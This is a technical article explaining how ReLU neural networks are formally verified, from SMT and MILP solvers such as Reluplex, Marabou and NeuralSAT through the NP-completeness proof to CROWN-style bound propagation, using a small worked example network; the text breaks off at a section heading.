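# Scaling the formal verification of neural networks: logic solvers and their combination with machine learning

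## What is being proved, and how network size is counted

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the trained network behaves as required on every input in some stated region. The field grew out of program verification, which proves that software meets its specification, and adopted its logic solvers. The main difficulty is scale. The first solvers could handle a handful of neurons, but the networks people want to check often have millions. Researchers have tried to close this gap with both better solvers and methods from machine learning.

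Testing cannot replace such a proof. A test checks only one input (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026), and even a tiny region of images contains far more inputs than anyone could run. Attacks that follow the network's gradients towards a misclassification find more errors than random tests, but still miss some. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how many in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, using a classifier of handwritten digits and letting every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.4. A standard attack found a misclassified image within that distance for 39.22% of the test images, while their exact verifier showed that one existed for 48.98%.

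### Networks, properties and verdicts

A neural network is a graph of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice in this field is the ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative input and leaves positive input unchanged. A ReLU network uses this function throughout its hidden layers. The network as a whole is made up of linear pieces, possibly a great many, and exact solvers depend on each piece being linear.

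For most tasks, nobody can write down exactly what the network should compute. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that recognising a cat correctly has no mathematical definition, which is why people use a network for it. Verification therefore checks narrower properties that can be defined mathematically. A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. For example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network should advise turning right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

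The most studied property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the predicted class. For an image x₀ of class c and a radius ε, the region contains every image whose pixels each lie within ε of the matching pixel of x₀. The condition is that the network scores c higher than every other class on all of those images. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of x₀, so each new image needs its own proof.

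The running example is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = a + b. The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. Each ReLU outputs the larger of zero and its input, so y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2, so the property is true, and y reaches 2 when x₁ = 1.

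A verifier works on an instance, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define as one network, one property and one time limit. "Proved" means that no input in the region breaks the property. "Counterexample" comes with an input that breaks it, which anyone can confirm by running the network. "Timeout" means that the verifier ran out of time before reaching either verdict. In the example, "y is below 2.5" should be proved, while "y is below 1.9" should yield a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Papers often report these verdicts with labels that can seem reversed, because the solver's task is to search for a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that none exists and the property holds, and "satisfiable" (SAT) means that the solver found one.

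A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, is an example of an unsound verifier. It samples many inputs, searches further from the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no output that breaks the property. On the example it would probably find y = 2 and be right, but in a larger network it could miss a higher peak between the samples. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

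A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound verifier can be incomplete. Suppose it bounds the example one neuron at a time and finds that a and b are each at most 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that a reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and b reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. The verifier has to answer "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues found that even on small digit classifiers, the best radius that incomplete methods could guarantee was less than half the true one. They also note that under a time limit, a complete verifier leaves some instances undecided too.

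Three techniques recur throughout the field. An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can all hold at once, so a user can give it the network and the negation of the property. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or a 1 for each ReLU that could be off or on. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes branch and bound for ReLU networks as splitting the problem into a case where a chosen neuron is on and a case where it is off, computing bounds for each, and splitting again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. The three techniques overlap a good deal. For instance, MILP solvers run a branch-and-bound search internally.

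### Four ways to count a network

Published limits for exact verification differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because the tools differ and partly because network size is counted in different units. Summaries of the field often give a single limit, such as "a few thousand nodes". *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that SMT solvers had until recently managed fewer than ten neurons, and sets thousands as the goal. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for general-purpose software verifiers at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a limit of roughly ten million parameters.

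A network's neuron count does not predict its parameter count, or vice versa. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Its first layer contains about 3.2 million neurons but only 1,792 parameters, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image. A later, fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons has over 100 million parameters.

For a solver that splits on neurons, the number of unstable neurons is a more informative count. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its computed bounds allow both positive and negative input, so the solver has to consider both cases. Both neurons in the example are unstable, since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2. If the region shrinks to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums stay above zero, so both ReLUs are always on and y is exactly 2x₁. The solver then has nothing to split,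 although the network is the same.

Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable neurons in five digit classifiers, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. The second-to-last column shows how many of the nine wrong digits their MILP verifier could rule out before the main search began. "Certified training" means training a network so that its properties are easier to prove, and "adversarial training" means training it on attacked images.

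| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable (mean) | Wrong digits ruled out early (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two-layer, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
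| One-layer, a different certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one took almost forty times as long to verify as the other. The 500-neuron network was the slowest, and the verifier left about 16% of its test images undecided after the limit of twenty minutes each. The number of unstable neurons explains much of this pattern but not all. The 500-neuron network has about as many unstable neurons as the largest network, yet it took nearly seven times as long. The early elimination of wrong digits probably accounts for part of that difference.

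The ReluSplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It takes a network and a property and generates a second network that computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. Kuper and colleagues observed that shape also matters, with many narrow layers generally easier for their solver than a few wide ones.

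The fourth count is the number of inputs. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the input region itself into small pieces and ignore the neurons. TLLVerifyBench, another competition benchmark, contains networks of up to 67 million parameters with only two inputs each, and several tools solved every instance in 2026. (Many of those parameters are zeros, which flatters the figure further.)

### Three networks behind the headline numbers

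ACAS Xu is a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its networks are the field's oldest standard test. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. They are tiny by any count, but the properties to be proved cover broad ranges of flight states rather than only inputs close to one data point. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the best tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each.

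VeriNet was for a time at the other end of the neuron count. In 2020 its developers, Henriksen and Lomuscio, reported results in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* on a network of 56,384 ReLU neurons that classifies small colour photographs. They gave VeriNet an hour for each of 50 images. At a radius of 0.05 it proved 49 images robust and found a counterexample for the other. At 0.2 it proved 37 robust. At 0.5 it proved none, found 13 counterexamples and left 37 images undecided. The radius is apparently on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make 0.5 half of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The claim that VeriNet verified a network of over 50,000 neurons would then hold only for changes too small to see or to store in such a file.

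Tjeng and colleagues had already verified a network with more neurons than VeriNet's, although Henriksen and Lomuscio believed theirs was the largest that any complete method had verified. The earlier network had 107,496 neurons, and verification timed out on only 0.31% of images, at a much larger radius than VeriNet's. However, it had gone through certified training and misclassified 73% of its unperturbed test images, while VeriNet's network was about 86% accurate. Which result is the bigger achievement depends on whether one cares more about neuron count or a usable classifier.

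The competition first used VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, in 2022. The properties in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) covered changes to anything from a single pixel to just over 95,000 input values. The organisers left out changes to the whole image because their file parser could not handle them. The 2026 description gives a range from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, proved all 18 properties that year. Its earlier times, in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. On this same network, 12 of the 18 proofs took about 17 seconds each and four took more than 1,000 seconds each.

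Small networks can be harder to verify than large ones. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties in 2026. It proved none on LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a drone controller, while two other tools proved 68. Ladner and colleagues list LSNC-ReLU at 275 parameters and six inputs. A claim about scale means little without the property and the time limit, which the competition combines with the network to define an instance.

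### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning can enter this process at five places. The test at each is whether an error in the learned component (any part whose behaviour is fitted to data) can make the verdict wrong or only delay it.

Machine learning techniques can help compute bounds and choose what to split without making a proof unsound. α,β-CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines and tunes the slopes of those lines by gradient ascent, the same family of procedures that trains networks, although it does not learn from data here. Any slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so bad tuning produces a looser bound and more work. A trained model may also pick which neuron to split, because the verifier still has to settle both the case where the neuron is on and the case where it is off, which together cover every input. A poor pick can cause a timeout,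 but it cannot lead the verifier to prove a false property.

Surrogates, which are simpler models analysed in place of the original network, are more dangerous because a proof about a surrogate carries over only if the difference between the two has a guaranteed limit. The LinearizeNN benchmark checks limits of this kind for a set of linear models that approximate a controller for taxiing aircraft. Each linear model has a margin for error, and the task is to prove that the network stays inside it. In 2026 the leading tools proved this for 59 of the 60 instances and found a counterexample in the last, so a proof that relied on the linear model in that region could have reached a false conclusion about the controller.

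Training a network to be easier to verify changes only the network. The verifier's results remain as reliable as before, because it checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained. If the training goes badly, fewer properties can be proved or the network is less accurate.

The fifth place is the verifier's own code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. A bug in the code that computes bounds can produce a false "proved", so this use fails the test unless something else checks the result. The same is true of code that people write by hand.

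Verifiers range from purely logical to hybrid. General-purpose software verifiers, which treat the network as an ordinary program, are close to the logical end. Reluplex, the SMT solver used for the first ACAS Xu proofs, added rules made specially for ReLUs. NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of a classical logic solver with approximate bounds on the network's outputs. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on bound propagation on graphics processors, but uses a MILP formulation for some of the smaller networks.

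## Exact solvers and why their work grows exponentially

An exact solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear rules. In the running example, either x₁ + x₂ is at least zero and a equals x₁ + x₂, or x₁ + x₂ is at most zero and a equals 0. Neuron b works the same way, and the rest of the network is linear. To prove that y stays below 2.5, the user gives the solver the input ranges, the two either-or statements, the equation y = a + b and the negated property, y ≥ 2.5. If no values satisfy all of these, the property is true.

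Once the solver fixes every neuron as on or off, the network becomes a single linear function. Linear programming, which is MILP without the whole-number variables, can then quickly check whether that function breaks the property. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations. *Learning to Split* (2025) calls each combination an activation pattern and gives the maximum number as 2^N for N ReLUs. The example has four patterns, while an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

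Solvers cope by ruling out many patterns at a time. Suppose the solver splits on a first, and splits on b only where it has to:

| Case | Output y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| a off | b | 2 |
| a on, b on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| a on, b off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

No case reaches 2.5, which proves the property. The proof is a tree with two splits and three leaves. Three leaves are enough for the four patterns because the first covers two of them, since b is at most 2 whether it is on or off. In a 300-neuron network, closing a branch after ten splits covers 2^290 patterns. Exact methods differ mainly in how early they can close a branch.

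### Early attempts with general-purpose solvers

The first attempts used general-purpose SMT solvers. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) mentions an early study of networks with six neurons, and another in which a pendulum controller with 26 neurons was already a challenge for a state-of-the-art solver. The second study is weak evidence about ReLUs because the controller used a curved activation function and the pendulum's motion was non-linear, so the solver had to handle more than the either-or choices that ReLUs create.

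In a cleaner test, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours. Two of the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that it had avoided splitting into cases on the three it solved, but had to split on the rest. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had built for such problems, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

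All eight questions had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exists. Splitting explains only part of the gap, because the SMT solvers also calculated with exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues say is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded arithmetic that Reluplex uses.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

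Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. The algorithm moves one of the out-of-range values back into range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold, which may push another value out of range. It stops when every value is in range, or when one is out of range and no other has room to compensate, which means there is no solution.

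Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum of its inputs and one for its output. It temporarily allows the output to differ from what the activation function would give for that sum. It treats the mismatch as another violated constraint, which it can repair by changing either variable.

For example, the solver can refute the false property "y is below 1.9" without splitting. It starts with every value at zero and looks for inputs with y ≥ 1.9. It raises y to 1.9 and, since y = a + b, raises a to 1.9 as well. Now a's output is 1.9 but its sum is still 0, so the solver raises the sum, which requires inputs such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. These make b's sum 0.1 while its output is still 0, so the solver sets b's output to 0.1 and y to 2.0. All the constraints now hold, so these inputs are a counterexample.

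A worse choice at the last step would have kept the solver busy for much longer. Suppose it keeps y at 1.9 and lowers a to 1.8 to make room for b. Then x₂ falls to 0.8, b's sum rises to 0.2, and b needs another repair, which disturbs a again. The solver keeps alternating between the two repairs in steps of 0.1. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits the neuron after the fifth, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

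Reluplex reduces the splitting in two further ways. It keeps tightening the range of every variable, and it doesn't need to split on a neuron whose sum can no longer change sign. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the rest. The solver also checks which splits caused a contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the first five, it undoes the last three at once.

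The first property that Katz and colleagues checked on all 45 ACAS Xu networks concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. The proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, or some 37,000 per network, which is a large number but far smaller than 2^300. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy.

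Their robustness tests show how quickly the cost can still grow. For one input to one of the networks, Reluplex proved robustness at every radius they tried:

| Radius | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

Checking a radius ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long on the same 300 neurons, probably because more of the neurons become unstable as the region grows.

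### The MILP encoding

MILP expresses the same either-or choice with a number that must be 0 or 1. For neuron a, let z be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and add a spare variable s:

- a − s = x₁ + x₂
- 0 ≤ a ≤ 2z
- 0 ≤ s ≤ 2(1 − z)

If z is 1, then s must be 0 and a equals x₁ + x₂. If z is 0, then a must be 0 and s equals −(x₁ + x₂). The 2s appear because the sum lies between −2 and 2. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an equivalent encoding for any ReLU and point out that it needs such bounds for every neuron. In general, these bounds exist only if the property limits every input.

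A stable neuron needs no z, because one linear equation describes it. The number of 0-or-1 variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

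The constants also affect how much splitting the solver has to do. A MILP solver starts by letting each z take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that gives an upper bound on y. In the example that bound is 3, so the solver has to split to prove that y is below 2.5. Replacing each 2 with 100 would also be correct, since the sums do lie between −100 and 100, but the starting bound would then be 101. Looser bounds require more splitting, so modern verifiers put much of their effort into computing tight ones.

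### Marabou

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced the original repair procedure. DeepSoI adds up how far each neuron's output is from what its ReLU requires and searches, partly at random, for values that bring the total to zero. In the unlucky run above, the total stays at 0.1 as the fault moves between a and b, so the lack of progress is clear from the start. When Marabou has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on this total.

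Marabou also reduces the computation needed for each split. Before the search begins, it adds a variable to each ReLU for the difference between output and input. That difference is zero when the neuron is on, so the solver can impose a case by changing one bound instead of adding an equation. Wu and colleagues measured that this cut the running time of the simplex part by more than half.

Marabou is a descendant of Reluplex, but it no longer relies on logic alone. After every split, it recomputes bounds for the whole network and passes them back to the search. It can also send the entire problem to Gurobi as a MILP. The developers added this option because each method solves instances that are hard for the other. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition but is not among the 2026 entrants.

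### Learning from conflicts

A plain tree search does not reuse facts found in one branch when it explores another. If neurons 1 and 5 cannot both be on, the solver may have to derive this again in thousands of branches. Solvers for true-or-false formulas, known as SAT solvers, addressed this repetition in the 1990s. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and record a clause, a statement that at least one of those choices must be different.

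Ehlers applied this to neural networks in a solver called Planet, in which a SAT solver chooses the on-or-off states and linear programming checks whether they are possible. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) developed the idea further in NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that Planet and Reluplex gave up the benefits of conflict learning by handling the on-or-off choices inside the arithmetic part of the solver. That seems unfair to Planet, which Ehlers describes as learning conflict clauses in the usual way.

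NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true-or-false variable. In each cycle, it chooses a neuron and a state, then applies its clauses to deduce what else must follow. It uses linear programming and bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible, and fixes the state of any neuron that the new bounds have made stable. If it finds a contradiction, it records a clause and backtracks.

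One of Duong and colleagues' examples has a solver that already knows four things:

- If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on.
- If neuron 2 is on, neuron 4 is on.
- If neuron 1 is on and neuron 5 is off, neuron 3 is on.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both on.

The solver turned neuron 5 off at its third choice and turns neuron 1 on at its sixth. Neurons 2, 4 and 3 must then be on, which is impossible. The solver traces the contradiction back to these two choices and derives a new clause: neuron 1 is off or neuron 5 is on. The fourth and fifth choices did not contribute to the contradiction, so the solver undoes every choice after the third. Neuron 5 is still off, so the new clause forces neuron 1 off.

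It is harder to say how much this helps on real networks. Duong and colleagues point out that a clause about c of n neurons rules out 2^(n−c) patterns. On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons. A clause of that size rules out 2^62,448 patterns, which is only one in every 65,536 possible patterns.

Duong and colleagues' main experiment used 60 instances that two leading verifiers could not solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them, but only 38 when it was prevented from restarting its search, which is the source of the reported 53% improvement. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures what restarting adds to learning. Duong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that restarting would achieve little without the clauses it carries over, but they did not test a version without learning. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses at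 the time, solved all 60, but its developers had tuned it for each benchmark and NeuralSAT's had not.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Dwyer, 2024) presents VeriStable, an extension of this approach by NeuralSAT's developers that searches for neurons that become stable partway through a proof. Other work reuses clauses from one instance in the next. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), this is sound if the network is the same and the new instance allows no inputs or violating outputs that the old one did not.

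The running example shows why the condition is needed. While proving that y is below 2.5, the solver learns a clause stating that a must be on in any counterexample. The clause also holds for "y is below 2.7", but not for "y is below 1.9", because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 turn a off and give y = 2. A solver that reused the clause in that case could miss real counterexamples.

### Why no method is fast on every network

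None of these techniques removes the exponential growth in the worst case, and probably nothing can. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems that are all equally hard in a precise sense. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and nobody has found one. ("Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

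The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem in this family. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "X₁ is true, or X₂ is false, or X₃ is true". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If every such formula can be rewritten as a small verification problem, then a verifier that is fast on all networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

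To build the network, give each variable Xᵢ an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The condition "Xᵢ is true" becomes the number xᵢ, and "Xᵢ is false" becomes 1 − xᵢ. Logicians call such a condition a literal. For each clause, compute

C = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three literals).

If all three literals are 0, then C is 0. If at least one is 1, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and C is 1. C never exceeds 1.

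Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 are a problem. Three literals of 0.5 add up to 1.5, so C is 1 although nothing is true. To prevent this, compute a penalty for each input:

H = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that. Between 0 and 1, it is zero at the two ends and positive everywhere else.

Let the network's output T be the sum of all the Cs minus the sum of all the Hs. With m clauses, T is at most m, and it reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Any counterexample to the property "T stays below m" is therefore a choice of true and false that satisfies the formula, and the property is true exactly when no such choice exists.

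An example formula has two clauses, "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" and "not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". Making X₁ true and the others false gives C = 1 for both and no penalty, so T = 2 and the formula has a solution. Setting all three inputs to 0.5 also gives C = 1 for both, but the penalties add up to 1.5, so T is only 0.5.

Katz and colleagues published the first proof along these lines, but Sälzer and Lange pointed out a mistake in it. The device meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange's repaired device is the function H with its sign reversed. They also fixed the other half of the argument, which has to show that a correct guess can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues guessed a counterexample, without showing that one exists with few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess an activation pattern and use linear programming to check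 whether any counterexample produces it.

The theorem implies that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the one above. Sälzer and Lange prove separately that it holds when the weights take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

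The theorem shows that a class of networks has some members that are very hard to verify, but not that a typical trained network is one of them. Sälzer and Lange correctly write that practical networks easily meet the conditions of their theorems, but this only places those networks in the class. The hard networks in the proof have weights that encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason to expect training on images or flight data to produce anything like them.

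But they also show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. A stable ReLU is just a linear function, so only the number of unstable ones matters.

The competition now has a benchmark called SAT ReLU. Judging by its name, it tests verifiers on networks built from such formulas. Ladner and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that the verifier ACT attempted in 2026.

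### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

Input splitting also proves the property in the running example. It cuts the range of x₂ into five pieces of width 0.4, and bounding a and b separately on each piece gives y ≤ 2.4. The proof uses five cases and no decisions about neurons.

When a network has few inputs, far fewer than 2^N patterns can occur. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 pieces.

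Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, found that input splitting works reasonably well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not on networks that process images. In an image network, each first-layer neuron adds up many inputs, so narrowing the range of one input barely narrows the range of the sum. If all inputs count equally, halving the range of one input out of five narrows the range of the sum by a tenth. With 784 inputs, one per pixel of a standard digit image, it narrows by less than a thousandth, and few neurons become stable. Halving the range of every input once would create 2^784 regions, about 10^236. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits on inputs by default only if the network has ten or fewer inputs.

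### The same function with more cases

A simple identity shows how a benchmark like ReluSplitter can add unstable neurons to a network without changing its output. For any numbers z and t,

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

In the smaller region of the running example, where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.4 and 0.4, both neurons are stable, and a solver can prove that y is below 2.2 without splitting. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.1 and 1.4. We can apply the identity to this sum, with t = 0.75, before it reaches neuron a, and do the same for b.

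Each input still produces the same output as before, but the network now has four unstable neurons instead of none. The starting bound of the MILP encoding rises from 2 to 2.4, so the solver has to split to prove a property it could previously prove without splitting.

Some of the added difficulty is artificial. In each new pair, one neuron is on exactly when the other is off, except when both receive zero. A solver that records this as a clause needs to discover it only once, so networks rewritten this way should suit conflict learning. ThanhVu Nguyen is an author of both ReluSplitter and NeuralSAT.

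### What pure logic offers in return

The greatest strength of these methods is that they can be used to check almost any property that a user can write as linear constraints. Local robustness needs only a box around one input, but Katz and colleagues also tried to check whether similar inputs give similar outputs across the whole input space. They put two copies of the network in one formula, which doubled the number of neurons, and they succeeded only on small networks.

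Researchers have since used Marabou on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers. They asked whether users can get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. For the vast majority of the job profiles examined, Marabou proved that they cannot, but for others it found cases where they can. It has also found infinite loops in the behaviour of a navigation robot.

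Exact solvers are sound and complete in theory, but Reluplex and most of its successors use rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

Finally, logic solvers can record proofs of their results. In the leaf where a and b are both on, the equations are y = a + b, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Adding them gives y = 2x₁, which is at most 2 and so contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The solver can record this proof as an instruction to add the three equations, each taken once. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradiction in a linear program has a short proof of this kind, which a separate program can check.

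In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) put these recipes to a second use. Their solver combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver and derives its conflict clauses from the proofs. In the example's third leaf, a is on and b is off, so a simple solver would record that this combination is impossible. But the proof uses only the facts that b is 0 and that a is at most 2, not the choice to turn a on. The solver can therefore record the stronger clause that b must be on, which rules out twice as many patterns.

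## Computing bounds with gradient descent on graphics processors

The leading verifiers split problems into cases, as exact solvers do, but most of their speed comes from how they bound each case. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how these verifiers bound many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The bounds are linear functions with adjustable numbers, which the verifier tunes by gradient descent.

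### Three bounds on the same output

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound a network that takes the least computation. It records one range per neuron. On the running example, it gives the loose bound from earlier, y ≤ 4.

Linear bounds keep more information. In the example, both neurons' sums lie between −2 and 2. On that range, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

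y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Raising x₂ raises a's sum and lowers b's by the same amount, so the x₂ terms cancel. Intervals don't track this connection between the two sums. Exact case analysis gives the true maximum of 2.

| Property | Intervals (y ≤ 4) | Linear bounds (y ≤ 3) | Case analysis (y ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is below 4.5 | proved | proved | proved |
| y is below 3.5 | unknown | proved | proved |
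| y is below 2.5 | unknown | unknown | proved |
| y is below 1.9 | unknown | unknown | counterexample |

### CROWN's backward pass

CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced, extends linear bounds to networks with many layers. To find an upper bound, it starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
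2. Replace each neuron with a line that depends on its own weighted sum. Use a line above the ReLU if the neuron's weight is positive, and a line below it if the weight is negative.
3. Write those sums in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function over the input region. If every input lies between −1 and 1, this is the constant term plus the absolute values of all the coefficients.

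Working backwards lets terms such as x₂ cancel before the verifier computes a numerical bound. It also gives the sign of each neuron's weight, which the verifier needs to choose the line.

For an unstable neuron whose sum z lies between l and u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line depends on l and u, so the verifier needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Suppose the example had one more neuron, c = ReLU(y − 2). This neuron is never on, since y never exceeds 2. But if the verifier has only established that y is between 0 and 4, it has to use the line c ≤ y/2, which gives c ≤ 1.5 when combined with y ≤ x₁ + 2. If the upper limit on y is tightened to 3, the line becomes c ≤ y/3 and the bound on c drops to 1. If it is tightened to 2, the neuron is stable and c is 0.

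CROWN finds these ranges by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and running a backward pass for it. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) write in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that this can easily become the slowest part of the calculation. They also point out that the backward pass resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. Verifiers can therefore use the same software and hardware as machine learning, while standard linear programming solvers are hard to run on a GPU.

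### Tuning the slopes

The line αz is never above the ReLU when α is between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z if z is positive and at most 0 if z is negative. The choice of α therefore affects only how tight the final bound is.

To see the effect, give the example a second output, q = x₁ + x₂ − 2a. This equals −|x₁ + x₂|, so its maximum is 0. Since a is at least α(x₁ + x₂),

q ≤ (1 − 2α)(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 2 × |1 − 2α|.

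With α at 0 or 1, the bound is 2. With α at 0.2, it is 1.2, and a small increase in α lowers it by four times as much. Gradient descent follows this slope to α = 0.5, where the bound is exactly 0. (The research papers usually bound a minimum from below, so they describe the same procedure as gradient ascent.)

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned all the slopes of a network together, a method now known as α-CROWN. With the same ranges for the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it also tunes the slopes used to compute those ranges, while a linear program takes the ranges as fixed. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of around 30 times over a basic verifier that uses linear programming.

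### Bringing in the splits

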